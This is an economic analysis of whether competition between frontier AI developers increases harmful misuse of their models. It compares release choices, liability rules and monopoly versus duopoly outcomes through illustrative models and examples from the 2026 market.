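# Does competition raise misuse risk from released frontier AI models?

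## Misuse, release choices and market structure

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models consider their rivals when deciding when to release them, to whom, and with what safeguards against harmful use. A developer that holds back a model or adds safeguards may lose customers to a rival that does neither, and people who want to do harm can go to that rival too. The question is whether competing developers lead to more harmful use than a single developer would, and whether ordinary users and everyone else end up better or worse off. Economic theory gives no single answer, because much depends on who pays for the damage and on what a would-be attacker could get elsewhere.

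Misuse means the use of a model by a person who intends harm to others, for example through fraud, a cyberattack or work on a weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misuse from malfunctions, in which a model proves unreliable or slips out of human control, and from systemic risks such as the effect on jobs. A person's intention separates misuse from malfunction, whatever the size of the damage. If an AI agent wipes a hospital's records by mistake, that is a malfunction, but it is misuse if a criminal ordered the deletion. Bengio and colleagues also found that AI-made scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain scarce. Without such data, nobody can directly compare the amount of misuse under competition with the amount under a single seller, so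 the argument has to rely mostly on formal models and individual cases.

### What a developer can still do after release

A model's weights are the numerical parameters set during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) treats release as a set of decisions about which assets to share, with whom, for what purposes, and how access should change over time. The decision about whether to share weights probably matters most for misuse, because it determines who controls the computers the model runs on.

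At one extreme, the developer withholds the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician of May 2026 as unreleased. When only staff use a model, the developer can see and stop any use of it, and has no public release to withdraw. Outsiders can misuse the model only by stealing it or recruiting an insider, but legitimate outside users get nothing from it.

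A developer can also restrict a model to selected users. Google did this with Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, when the testing company Artificial Analysis put the model at the top of its index while the public could not yet buy it (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic gave its Mythos models only to a select group of companies, for cybersecurity reasons. With selected users, the developer knows who each customer is, can log what they ask, and can close an account. The restriction may be only a first stage. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to some organisations first and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and other customers over the following days, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. Restricting access works much better while the weights stay on the developer's own servers. Kapoor and colleagues point to Meta's LLaMA 1, released in March 2023, as proof that limits on who may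 hold a model's weights are hard to enforce.

Most frontier models reach the public as a hosted service with safeguards. Anyone who pays can send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer trains the model to refuse some requests, monitors traffic or checks identities. The developer can see requests and replies (unless it has promised not to keep them), block a single answer, ban an account or quickly tighten the rules. It can also withdraw the model. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on its index and, in the same announcement, listed it as unavailable. Kapoor and colleagues write that developers can restrict malicious users "in theory". In practice, a developer has to recognise misuse before it can block it, and a request to find a flaw in a piece of software looks much the same from an attacker as from the engineer who maintains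 it. Strict safeguards therefore block some legitimate users too. The value that legitimate users lose through wrongful refusals, checks or delay is called friction.

With open weights, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter them. By default the developer cannot see how the model is then used. Kapoor and colleagues note a partial exception, which is that companies specialising in hosting such models know which model a customer is running, and a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. That monitoring would not cover a user with a private machine, who can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests. The developer can prohibit some uses in the licence, but a criminal will ignore it. The developer can also stop offering the file, but cannot revoke the copies already made. People want open weights because of these same properties.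 A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to anybody, and researchers can study a version that will not disappear.

A release is restricted if only selected users get access or if the model is offered as a hosted service with safeguards. It is unrestricted if anyone can pay for access or download the model without facing a barrier aimed at harmful use. Open-weight releases are usually unrestricted in practice, and a hosted service without safeguards would be too.

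None of these choices determines the amount of harm by itself. Kapoor and colleagues propose measuring marginal risk, which for open weights means the misuse they add beyond what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already allow. In 2024 they judged the existing research insufficient to estimate marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. That judgement is dated, because the models of that time were far weaker than today's, but marginal risk is still a sound measure and applies to hosted models as well.

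### Equilibrium, harm and who pays

A monopoly is a market with one developer, a duopoly has two competing developers, and an oligopoly has a few sellers. Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that sellers who control a market can hurt their customers by charging too much or by letting quality decline.

An equilibrium is a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose a developer sets a price and a level of checking. Some people sign up, some criminals look elsewhere, and the developer and users keep adjusting to each other. When nobody wants to adjust any further, the market is in equilibrium, and the harmful use that remains is the equilibrium misuse. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) applies the same idea to developers dividing their investment among coding, mathematics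 and other skills, where each picks the best division given what the others have picked. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody in it. For example, two developers might both end up not checking their customers' identities, even though each would prefer that both did.

Much of the harm from misuse falls on people who neither built nor bought the model, such as a pensioner whom a fraudster calls. This is external harm, and liability is the part of it that the developer has to pay for. Suppose misusers of a model cause $10 million of external harm and courts make the developer pay $2 million. A developer that considers only its own finances will then spend at most $2 million to prevent the harm, because it doesn't have to pay for the other $8 million.

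### Two ways to count the gain

Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for a product, less what they did pay. For an AI model the calculation also has to allow for friction. If legitimate user *i* would value the unhindered model at $v_i$, loses $f_i$ to friction and pays the price $p$, then the users' gain is

$$U = \sum_i (v_i - f_i - p),$$

summed over the legitimate users who buy. Society's gain adds the developers' combined profit $\Pi$, taken before any liability payments, and subtracts external harm $H$:

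$$W = U + \Pi - H.$$

Liability does not appear in $W$ because the victim receives what the developer pays. Liability affects $W$ only by changing what developers do. Both counts exclude the misuser's gains. For rare catastrophes, $H$ is an expected value, the probability of the event times the damage, and people who agree on everything else can disagree about that probability by orders of magnitude.

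Users' gain and society's gain can move in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 legitimate users each value a model at $100 a month, lose $10 to friction and pay $40. Together they gain $50,000. If each user costs the developer $10 to serve, its profit is $30,000, and with external harm of $20,000 society gains $60,000. If a second developer enters and the price falls to $20, the users' gain rises to $70,000 and the developers' combined profit drops to $10,000 (leaving aside the cost of training a second model). If misuse doesn't change, society still gains $60,000, because the price cut only moves money from developers to users. But if the lower price also attracts enough misusers to raise external harm to $35,000, society's gain falls to $45,000 even though the users are $20,000 better off. Society's gain could also rise if the lower price brought in legitimate users who could not afford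 the model before and few misusers came with them.

### The market in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and the order among them changes within weeks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the fifth version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, and Google's best model had 50. The next day, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59. By 17 November, Anthropic was ahead again with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, priced 20% below its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place, with token prices 25% below Carbon's (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The order also depends on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026)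 put GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has led it for much more than three months.

The number of competing developers depends on how they are counted. Artificial Analysis found in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) that six developers had a model above 50 points in July 2026 on the version of the index then in use, up from two in early June. Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z AI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that studies the economies of mostly rich countries, counts the developers that offer the best model available for a given price. On that measure, the number at the frontier rose from two to eight in three years. The number of developers making language models rose from 9 in January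 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80%. Raman and colleagues found the same crowding in ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. (On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons.) For misuse, the useful count is the number of developers that offer a model good enough for a particular harmful task, which is probably nearly all of them for a fraudulent email but only a few for a sophisticated cyberattack.

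No developer has a monopoly on frontier AI in 2026, though some scholars expect one to emerge. They argue that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. This seems to fit, since training a frontier model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. Goldstein and Salib reply that the training cost is modest relative to the size of the market. They compare the roughly $100 million cost of training GPT-4 with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which they put at over $13 billion. They add that followers can match an older frontier model for a small fraction of its original cost. The OECD also sees a contested lead, but it calls the market "highly oligopolistic" and expects the risks to competition to grow, because a few firms control the chips and cloud computing on which every developer depends. These positions differ mainly about the future, and for 2026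 monopoly is only a point of comparison.

The market for frontier models has more than two sellers, and their products differ, so it doesn't fit the textbook duopoly in which two firms sell the same product and buyers choose the cheaper one. Raman and colleagues found that Google's and Meta's models are relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's fall into a different group. Many customers also buy from several developers at once. In a survey of large companies by a16z, a venture capital firm with a stake in the industry's success, 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% must have used both. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) interprets users' willingness to keep paying several times the price of open models as a sign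 that switching is costly. There are also developers that trail the leaders and publish their weights some months later, and a two-seller economic model leaves them out unless someone adds them.

A rival could change the amount of misuse in any of four ways. Competition can lower prices for everyone, including criminals. It can push developers to loosen restrictions that annoy customers, or to tighten them where customers reward care. Developers who want to be first can release a model earlier, perhaps before its safeguards are ready. And a rival's model can give misusers a capability that another developer withholds.

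## One seller and two sellers of the same model

The effect of a rival on prices and restrictions is easiest to see in a simplified case where the model already exists and either one company sells it or two sell identical copies. No published paper appears to compare the amount of misuse in these two markets, with and without restrictions. Some papers model misuse but study only one developer's decision, and others model competing developers but study a danger other than misuse.

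### What the existing models leave out

None of the following three papers compares one seller with two. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares four release policies for a single laboratory, ranging from restricted access to open weights with minimal safeguards. An attacker in that paper may turn to a substitute, such as a comparable foreign release, but the paper does not examine how two sellers would respond to each other's prices and restrictions. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) also studies one laboratory's decision, with an attacker and a defender racing over software vulnerabilities. Gans's *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for flaws.

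Economic models with several developers are mostly about accidents. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), each player chooses how tightly to restrict a risky technology and then uses it against the others. Looser restrictions give a player an advantage but make the technology more likely to "blow up". The players end up highly reckless even if they value winning much less than they fear the damage. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms racing to build artificial general intelligence share a fixed pool of resources. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety, so if one of them succeeds, a catastrophe is more likely. Neither paper is about a paying customer who intends harm. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci compare competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit, which is close to a comparison of duopoly and monopoly,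 but they study when firms deploy.

### An illustration with made-up numbers

The following example puts misuse and competition together. It is an illustration and not an estimate, so the comparisons matter more than the levels.

Suppose there are 1 million legitimate users and 200,000 malicious ones, written as 1 and 0.2. The value users in each group place on the model is spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for $100 a month. A user buys if the model is worth more to them than its price. Serving a user costs the seller nothing. Restrictions keep out 80% of malicious users and create friction that lowers the model's value by 0.1 for every legitimate user, but not for malicious users who get past the checks. Misuse is the number of malicious users who obtain the model. If there are two sellers, they compete on price, and each user picks the one with the lower total of price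 and friction.

The restriction figures substitute for measurements that are hard to find. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) called for empirical estimates of what it named the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". Three years later, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* still recommends measuring safeguards' deterrence of misuse separately from the friction they cause.

With a single seller and no restrictions, a price of $p$ attracts $1-p$ legitimate users and $0.2(1-p)$ malicious ones, so the seller's profit is $1.2\,p(1-p)$. Profit is highest at a price of 0.5, where misuse is 0.10. With two sellers of the same model, either can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, as long as the price is above zero. The price therefore falls to zero, all 0.2 malicious users get the model, and misuse doubles to 0.20. Misuse rises even though neither seller has become less careful, because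 the price of 0.5 had kept out half of the malicious users along with half of the legitimate ones.

Next, suppose a rule forces every seller to restrict. A legitimate user now buys only if the model is worth at least $p+0.1$, so $0.9-p$ of them buy. Only 0.04 of the malicious users can get past the checks, and $0.04(1-p)$ of them buy. A monopolist maximises $p(0.94-1.04p)$ by charging about 0.45, and misuse is about 0.022. With two sellers the price is zero again and misuse is 0.04.

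| Market | Price | Legitimate users' value, after friction | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, unrestricted | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.100 |
| Duopoly, unrestricted | 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Monopoly, restricted | 0.45 | 0.303 | 0.022 |
| Duopoly, restricted | 0 | 0.405 | 0.040 |

The value column adds up what the model is worth to the legitimate users who buy it, without subtracting the price. Let $h$ be the external harm from each unit of misuse. Among the unrestricted markets, duopoly is better for society if

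$$0.5-0.2h > 0.375-0.1h,$$

that is, if $h$ is below 1.25. In other words, cheap access is worth having unless the average misuser does more than 1.25 times as much damage as the keenest legitimate customer would be willing to pay. For spam that is probably a safe bet, but for an attack on a hospital it clearly isn't.

This count ignores the money that misusers pay. A monopolist collects 0.05 from them, and the general formula for society's gain would include that as profit, which would lower the threshold from 1.25 to 0.75. It seems odd to count misusers' payments as a gain to society, so the rest of the example leaves them out of the welfare count, though they greatly affect what the seller does.

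The restricted duopoly gives legitimate users more value than the unrestricted monopoly (0.405 against 0.375) and has less than half the misuse (0.04 against 0.10). A high price is a crude safeguard because it excludes legitimate and malicious users in the same proportion, whereas the restrictions in the example remove 80% of malicious users and only 10% of legitimate ones. If both markets are restricted, duopoly still does better as long as $h$ is below about 5.6. Monopoly pricing also does harm that the example leaves out. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) show in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that when AI suppliers use their market power, usage fees raise costs for the businesses that buy from them, and access fees keep some businesses out.

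### Why a seller drops its restrictions

Without a rule, sellers choose their own restrictions. Suppose first that they face no liability, and that two restricted sellers both charge zero and earn nothing. One of them drops its restrictions. Its product is now better by 0.1 for every legitimate user, so it can charge just under 0.1 and still attract all of them. It sells to 0.9 legitimate users and also to 0.144 malicious users whom its rival turns away, and earns

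$$0.1\times(0.9+0.144)\approx 0.104.$$

About six-sevenths of this comes from legitimate customers who are glad to avoid the checks, so the seller would gain from dropping its restrictions even if it earned nothing from misusers. Misuse rises from 0.04 to 0.184, since nearly everyone the restricted seller blocks can buy from the other.

The rival can then drop its own restrictions and undercut on price. The two keep cutting prices until both offer the model unrestricted and free, and earn nothing. Neither can then do better by changing course alone. A seller that brought its restrictions back would lose every legitimate customer and prevent no misuse, because the people it blocked could use the other copy for free.

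*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes a fictional version of this situation. Two rival laboratories decide whether to enforce strict safeguards. For each, the best outcome is to loosen its own while the other stays strict, and the worst is to be the only strict one. Both prefer both being strict to both being loose. But loosening is the better choice whatever the other does, so both loosen. The scenario doesn't show how real laboratories behave. Its laboratories want high-paying borderline and malicious customers, while the sellers in the worked example mostly want legitimate ones. Real developers are probably tempted more often to loosen safeguards for legitimate customers, such as software engineers who reasonably complain about repeated refusals. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found provisions in some companies' safety policies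 that let a company weaken its protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

However, a monopolist drops its restrictions too, because it earns 0.300 without them and 0.212 with them. About 0.048 of the 0.088 difference comes from legitimate users and 0.040 from malicious ones. In this example, then, the rival doesn't cause the lack of safeguards. If nobody has to pay for harm, sellers have no financial reason to restrict the model whether there are one or two of them, and the whole increase in misuse from 0.10 to 0.20 comes from the lower price.

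A seller willing to give up 0.088 in profit to reduce misuse could bring it down to 0.022 as a monopolist, but could not reduce it at all while a rival sold the same model without restrictions. This favors monopoly only if the monopolist is willing to give up that profit.

### When sellers pay for misuse

Now suppose each seller has to pay 1.2 for every unit of misuse by its own customers. This reverses the ranking.

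An unrestricted monopolist now earns $1.2(1-p)(p-0.2)$, because the 0.2 malicious users for every legitimate one add an average of 0.2 to the cost of serving a customer. It raises its price to 0.6 and earns 0.192, and misuse is 0.08. With restrictions, its best price would be 0.475 and it would earn slightly less, about 0.187, so it stays unrestricted.

Two unrestricted sellers would compete the price down to 0.2, which just covers their liability. Either could then gain by adding restrictions and charging just under 0.1. Legitimate users would switch to it because their total cost, including friction from the restrictions, would be just under 0.2. The restricted seller would earn about 0.04, and its rival would be left with the malicious users, each of whom pays 0.2 and costs the rival 1.2. Once both sellers restrict, competition lowers the price to about 0.051. A seller that dropped its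 restrictions would have to charge about 0.166 to break even, but legitimate users pay only 0.151 at the restricted rival, including friction. Both sellers therefore keep their restrictions, and misuse is about 0.038, less than half the monopoly level. Legitimate users also get more value, 0.404 compared with 0.320 under monopoly.

The sellers with no profit to spare are the ones who pay for safeguards, because a higher price offsets more of the liability a misuser causes. Suppose a seller adds restrictions and cuts its price by 0.1 to make up for the friction, so that it keeps the same legitimate customers. This costs either a monopolist or a duopolist 0.1 per legitimate customer. A misuser who causes liability of 1.2 costs the monopolist a net 0.6 after paying the monopoly price of 0.6, but costs the duopolist 1.0 after paying the competitive price of 0.2. Restrictions therefore save the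 monopolist about 0.085 per legitimate customer, which is less than the 0.1 they cost, and save the duopolist about 0.15, which is more.

To test this explanation, suppose the seller must give the victims whatever the misusers paid, on top of the 1.2. The monopolist then earns 0.177 with restrictions and 0.144 without, so it restricts, and misuse under monopoly falls to 0.021. The duopolists also restrict, and misuse under duopoly is still about 0.038, so it is again higher than under monopoly. The reversal therefore depends on the monopolist keeping the misusers' payments.

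It also needs liability to lie in a fairly narrow range:

| Liability per unit of misuse | Monopolist | Misuse under monopoly | Duopolists | Misuse under duopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrestricted | 0.100 | Unrestricted | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | Unrestricted | 0.092 | Unrestricted | 0.183 |
| 1.2 | Unrestricted | 0.080 | Restricted | 0.038 |
| 2 | Restricted | 0.020 | Restricted | 0.037 |

With these numbers, both duopolists reliably restrict once liability reaches about 1.05, and the monopolist does so at about 1.29. From about 0.81 to 1.05, the duopolists have no stable pair of choices, because each keeps wanting to change its policy or price in response to the other. The range from 1.05 to 1.29 is the only one where both duopolists restrict and the monopolist does not, and duopoly has less misuse there. Above 1.29, all sellers restrict, and duopoly again has more misuse because its price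 is lower. The example shows that competition can reduce misuse, but it gives little reason to expect that it usually will. It also suggests that the level of liability matters more than the number of sellers, since raising liability from zero to 2 cuts misuse by about 80% in either market, while adding a second seller at most doubles it.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a related effect further down the supply chain. One provider sells access to its model to several competing firms, for instance travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. The firms then negotiate their fees, add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost the firms money, and more training makes accidents rarer. With two firms, the sales of firm $i$ per consumer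 are

$$q_i=\frac{2-\gamma-2c_i+\gamma c_j}{(2-\gamma)(2+\gamma)},$$

where $c_i$ is the firm's cost per unit, including accidents and any usage fee, $c_j$ is its rival's cost, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more alike the two firms' products are. A firm that makes its chatbot safer lowers $c_i$, which raises its own sales and reduces its rival's. An owner of both firms would count the rival's lost sales as a cost, but a competing firm ignores them. This is why Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, since the fees it can negotiate return only part of the benefit to it.

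Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so the competition is between firms that deploy a model, not between frontier model developers. It also covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophes. As in the worked example, the seller bears a loss when something goes wrong, which gives a competitor a reason to be safer. In Tsoy's model, a travel agency bears that loss because its customers notice bad advice. With misuse, the victim is often a stranger to the seller, and the seller bears a loss only if a court, a regulator or public anger imposes one.

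### Which assumptions matter

The duopoly price falls to its minimum because the two products are identical. If the models differed enough for both sellers to charge 0.25, unrestricted misuse would be 0.15 instead of 0.20. The price effect shrinks as the sellers gain market power, and disappears if two sellers can charge as much as one.

Strong price competition seems a reasonable assumption for ordinary subscribers. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card payments by 174 million US consumers. Only 20% to 45% of paying customers stay with the same AI provider for a year, depending on the provider, and switching increases around major model releases. Egan and colleagues estimate that consumers are very sensitive to price, care much less about which provider they use than about having AI at all, and see the services as increasingly close substitutes.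 This suggests that switching is fairly easy for consumers, though it may well be harder for a company that has built its software around one model. Open models also put pressure on prices. According to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*, in May 2026 the most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens (word fragments), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25.

The reversal under liability depends much less on the products being identical. By the same per-customer arithmetic, a seller with liability of 1.2 still benefits from restrictions if it would otherwise charge less than about 0.51. Two sellers with moderately different products would probably still restrict.

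The assumption that malicious users care about the price is more doubtful. Suppose all 0.2 of them would buy at any price a seller might charge. Without restrictions or liability, misuse is then 0.20 under both monopoly and duopoly. With liability of 1.2, the monopolist and both duopolists restrict, and misuse is 0.04 in both markets. In each case, competition still benefits legitimate users but doesn't change misuse. The price effect therefore comes entirely from malicious users whom a higher price would deter.

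The number of such misusers probably depends on the crime. Egan and colleagues found that about 2.9% of US consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them on plans costing $30 a month or less. A fraudster who expects to steal thousands of dollars won't be deterred by $30, and one who can manage with a free version pays nothing whoever the seller is. But a long automated cyberattack that used a billion output tokens would cost $25,000 at the higher of the two May prices and $1,150 at the lower. That might deter an amateur but would be unlikely to deter a government. Sytsma (2026), of the research organisation RAND, models a similar process over time in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, in which more people and groups find a dangerous capability worth having as the cost of acquiring it falls. Sytsma's framework covers how capabilities spread after the frontier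 has first reached them, rather than two sellers undercutting each other, but it supports the general point that costs exclude some would-be attackers.

Liability also depends on tracing misuse to a seller. The expected payment of 1.2 in the example assumes that every misuse is traced to the seller whose model the misuser had. If victims could trace only half of all misuse, the expected payment would be 0.6. The monopolist and both duopolists would then drop their restrictions, and misuse would be 0.09 with one seller and 0.18 with two. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Much misuse causes harm of this kind. For example, someone who receives a convincing fraudulent email will rarely know whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

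A second seller could make tracing harder still. If only one company sells a capable model, a victim who can show that AI was involved knows whom to sue. If two companies sell identical models, the victim also needs to show which company's copy the attacker used, perhaps from the sellers' logs. Suppose victims can trace all misuse under monopoly but only half under duopoly. At a liability of 1.2, misuse is then 0.08 with one seller and 0.18 with two, so the duopolists no longer have an advantage.

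### Whether a single seller takes more account of harm

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, suggest that producers in a concentrated market may "better internalize" safety risks, including malicious use, that is, weigh harm to others as if it were their own. They reason that competitive pressure might lead developers to deploy products faster and spend less on safety research. They add that one responsible developer would give society more time to understand and regulate the technology, and that a small number of developers is easier to monitor.

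Being the only seller doesn't make a company pay for harm to strangers. In the worked example, the monopolist without liability ignores external harm just as completely as the duopolists do. Misuse is lower under monopoly because the monopolist sells less to everyone. The internalisation argument works only if some cost of misuse falls on the industry as a whole, so that a single seller bears all of that cost while each of two sellers bears only part.

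Without liability, public backlash could still make misuse costly to the industry. Suppose each unit of misuse costs the industry 1.2 in lost trust and new regulation, and two sellers share that cost equally, regardless of whose customer was responsible. A monopolist bears the full 1.2 and behaves as it did under liability, with misuse of 0.08. Now suppose there are two sellers, both offering restricted models at a price of zero. A seller that drops its restrictions gains 0.104 in revenue, as before, and adds 0.144 to total misuse. It bears only half of the resulting cost, about 0.086, so dropping the restrictions is profitable. The rival then does the same, the price returns to zero, and misuse ends up at 0.20.

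The same cost of 1.2 therefore leads to opposite results depending on who bears it. If each seller pays for its own customers' misuse, two sellers produce 0.038 and one produces 0.08. If the cost falls on the industry, two sellers produce 0.20 and one still produces 0.08. Vipra and Korinek's argument is strong in the second case and weak in the first. Real developers probably face both kinds of cost. A lawsuit is brought against a particular company, while a law passed after a serious attack would bind all developers, including those whose models were not involved.

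Vipra and Korinek warn that concentration carries risks too, because a few large firms with monopoly profits could build more powerful models sooner. In the example, that would raise the harm per misuser, $h$, even if the number of misusers stayed the same. They also expect concentration to increase regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over their regulators. This could undo the benefit of having one seller. If a monopolist facing liability of 2 lobbied it down to zero, misuse would rise from 0.020 to 0.100, well above the 0.037 for two sellers who still faced liability of 2.

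Vipra and Korinek (2024) presented a revised version to an economic policy panel, and it is more balanced. It adds that concentration may itself reduce the incentive to take precautions, though a responsible monopolist might still develop AI in a more controlled way. Neither version formally models misuse or includes data on it, so the internalisation claim is a hypothesis about incentives. The market has also changed since 2023, when GPT-4 had a clear lead and it was natural to ask whether the leader should be left alone.

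The Civitas Institute, a think tank, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that a market protected from competition by consolidation or regulation serves the public poorly. It lists conditions under which competition would produce AI aligned with society's interests, the first being that consumers understand how likely and how severe a product's risks are. Informed consumers help with faults that hurt the buyer, as with the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, but they help less with misuse, because even a perfectly informed buyer may prefer the product with fewer checks. A bank has good reason to pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its own accounts, but much less reason to do so for one that fraudsters can't use against another bank's customers.

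## How rivalry changes the date of release

A developer must also decide when to release its model. An early release brings in revenue sooner and may secure a lasting lead, while waiting gives the developer time to find out whether the model is dangerous. Choi and colleagues study this decision in a two-period game, first with one developer and then with two. The danger in their game is that the technology turns out to be unsafe, which only partly resembles misuse.

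### One developer

At the start, the developer doesn't know whether its technology is safe, and the chance that it is unsafe is $\lambda$. A safe technology earns a profit of 1 in each period on the market and gives customers a surplus of $C$. An unsafe one causes harm of $D$ in the period of its release, and the developer pays $L$ of that as liability. If the developer releases the technology, everyone knows by the end of that period whether it is safe. Choi and colleagues assume that release is reversible, so the developer can withdraw an unsafe technology before it does further damage.

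A developer that waits can use the first period for a beta test, a trial before public release. The test never raises a false alarm, but it catches an unsafe technology only with probability $\beta$. If $\delta$ is the weight of the second period relative to the first, the developer's expected profit is

$$(1+\delta)(1-\lambda)-\lambda L$$

if it releases at once, and

$$\delta\left[(1-\lambda)-(1-\beta)\lambda L\right]$$

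if it waits and releases only after a clean test. Releasing at once earns an extra period of revenue, and waiting reduces the expected liability.

Suppose liability is 9 times one period's profit, the test catches 75% of unsafe technologies, and the two periods count equally. (The numbers here and in the examples below are illustrative.) At a risk of 15%, releasing at once is worth 0.35 of one period's profit and waiting is worth about 0.51, so the developer waits. It would release at once if the risk were below about 13% and never release if it were above about 31%. If the test caught fewer than half of unsafe technologies, the developer would not use it, and would either release at once or never release.

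Society's calculation has the same form, with $1+C$ in place of the developer's profit of 1 and $D$ in place of $L$. Choi and colleagues show that the developer and society agree on the date if

$$\frac{D-L}{L}=\frac{C}{1},$$

that is, if the harm not covered by liability, divided by liability, equals consumer surplus divided by profit. Liability should therefore be $D/(1+C)$. To check this, let consumer surplus be 1 and total harm 18. Uncovered harm is then 9, and both ratios equal 1. At a risk of 15%, society gains 0.70 from immediate release and about 1.03 from waiting, exactly twice the developer's figures. Since every payoff doubles, society and the developer rank the options in the same way at any level of risk.

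If the developer were liable for only 4, it would release at once at any risk below 25%, although society would want it to wait at 13% or above. A single developer can therefore release too early even without a rival. If it were liable for the full 18, it would be too cautious and wait at any risk above about 7%, because it would pay for all of the harm but earn only half of the benefit.

### Two developers and the value of a lead

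With two developers, the payoffs depend on who releases first. If both are on the market, they share the revenue and the liability equally. (The main version leaves out price competition.) But if only one releases in the first period and its technology proves safe, it has a first-mover advantage and keeps a share $k$ of the market, more than half, when the other arrives.

Choi and colleagues give several reasons for a first-mover advantage. Early users generate data that can improve the model, and a developer with a better model in-house can use it to build the next one faster. Customers who have adapted their work to one product also find it hard to switch.

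The two technologies may also share flaws, since developers build them in similar ways. A correlation parameter $\rho$ runs from 0, where one technology's safety is independent of the other's, to 1, where both are safe or both are unsafe.

The pressure to release early is easiest to see with a perfect test and perfectly correlated risks. Keep liability at 9 and suppose the risk is 11%. A release in the first period brings expected revenue of 0.89 and expected liability of 0.99, a loss of 0.10. A single developer would wait, because the test will tell it everything that a release would. Two developers would also earn the most between them if both waited. But a developer that releases alone gains a larger share of the later market, and this is worth

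$$G=\delta\,\Pr(\text{both safe})\left(k-\tfrac12\right).$$

If the first mover keeps 70% of the market, $G$ is about 0.18, which outweighs the loss of 0.10. Each developer therefore does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. In what Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom, both release early and earn 0.395 each, although each would have earned 0.445 if both had waited.

At a risk of 12%, the expected loss doubles to 0.20 and $G$ is still about 0.18, so a developer no longer gains by releasing alone. But if it expects its rival to release, it also expects to split the first-period loss with that rival. Its half is only 0.10, so it releases too. There are two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both release only because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute the second to fear of missing out. Both developers would prefer the first, but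 neither can bring it about alone. At 14%, waiting is better whatever the rival does.

The table gives one developer's expected profit in each case, with a first-mover share of 70% and perfectly correlated risks. The last row uses the weaker test.

| Chance unsafe | Share of unsafe technologies the test catches | Both release | Both wait | It releases alone | It waits, rival releases | Equilibrium |
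|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 100% | 0.395 | 0.445 | 0.523 | 0.267 | Both release |
| 12% | 100% | 0.340 | 0.440 | 0.416 | 0.264 | Both release, or both wait |
| 14% | 100% | 0.230 | 0.430 | 0.202 | 0.258 | Both wait |
| 15% | 75% | 0.175 | 0.130 | 0.095 | 0.255 | Both wait |

With a perfect test, rivalry changes the release date only for risks between 10% and about 13.5%. Below 10%, a developer with no rivals would also release at once. The upper limit would be about 11% if the first mover kept 55% of the market, and would approach 18% if the first mover kept nearly all of it. The limit also depends on how long the lead lasts. If the second period counted five times as much as the first, a 70% share would support early release at risks of up to 25%.

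The size of the first-mover advantage therefore matters a great deal, but it is uncertain. Egan and colleagues found frequent switching, and leads on capability rankings are short, which suggests that the advantage is small among ordinary subscribers. It is probably larger among business customers. Choi and colleagues also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data advantage may be weak where a model soon stops improving with more user data.

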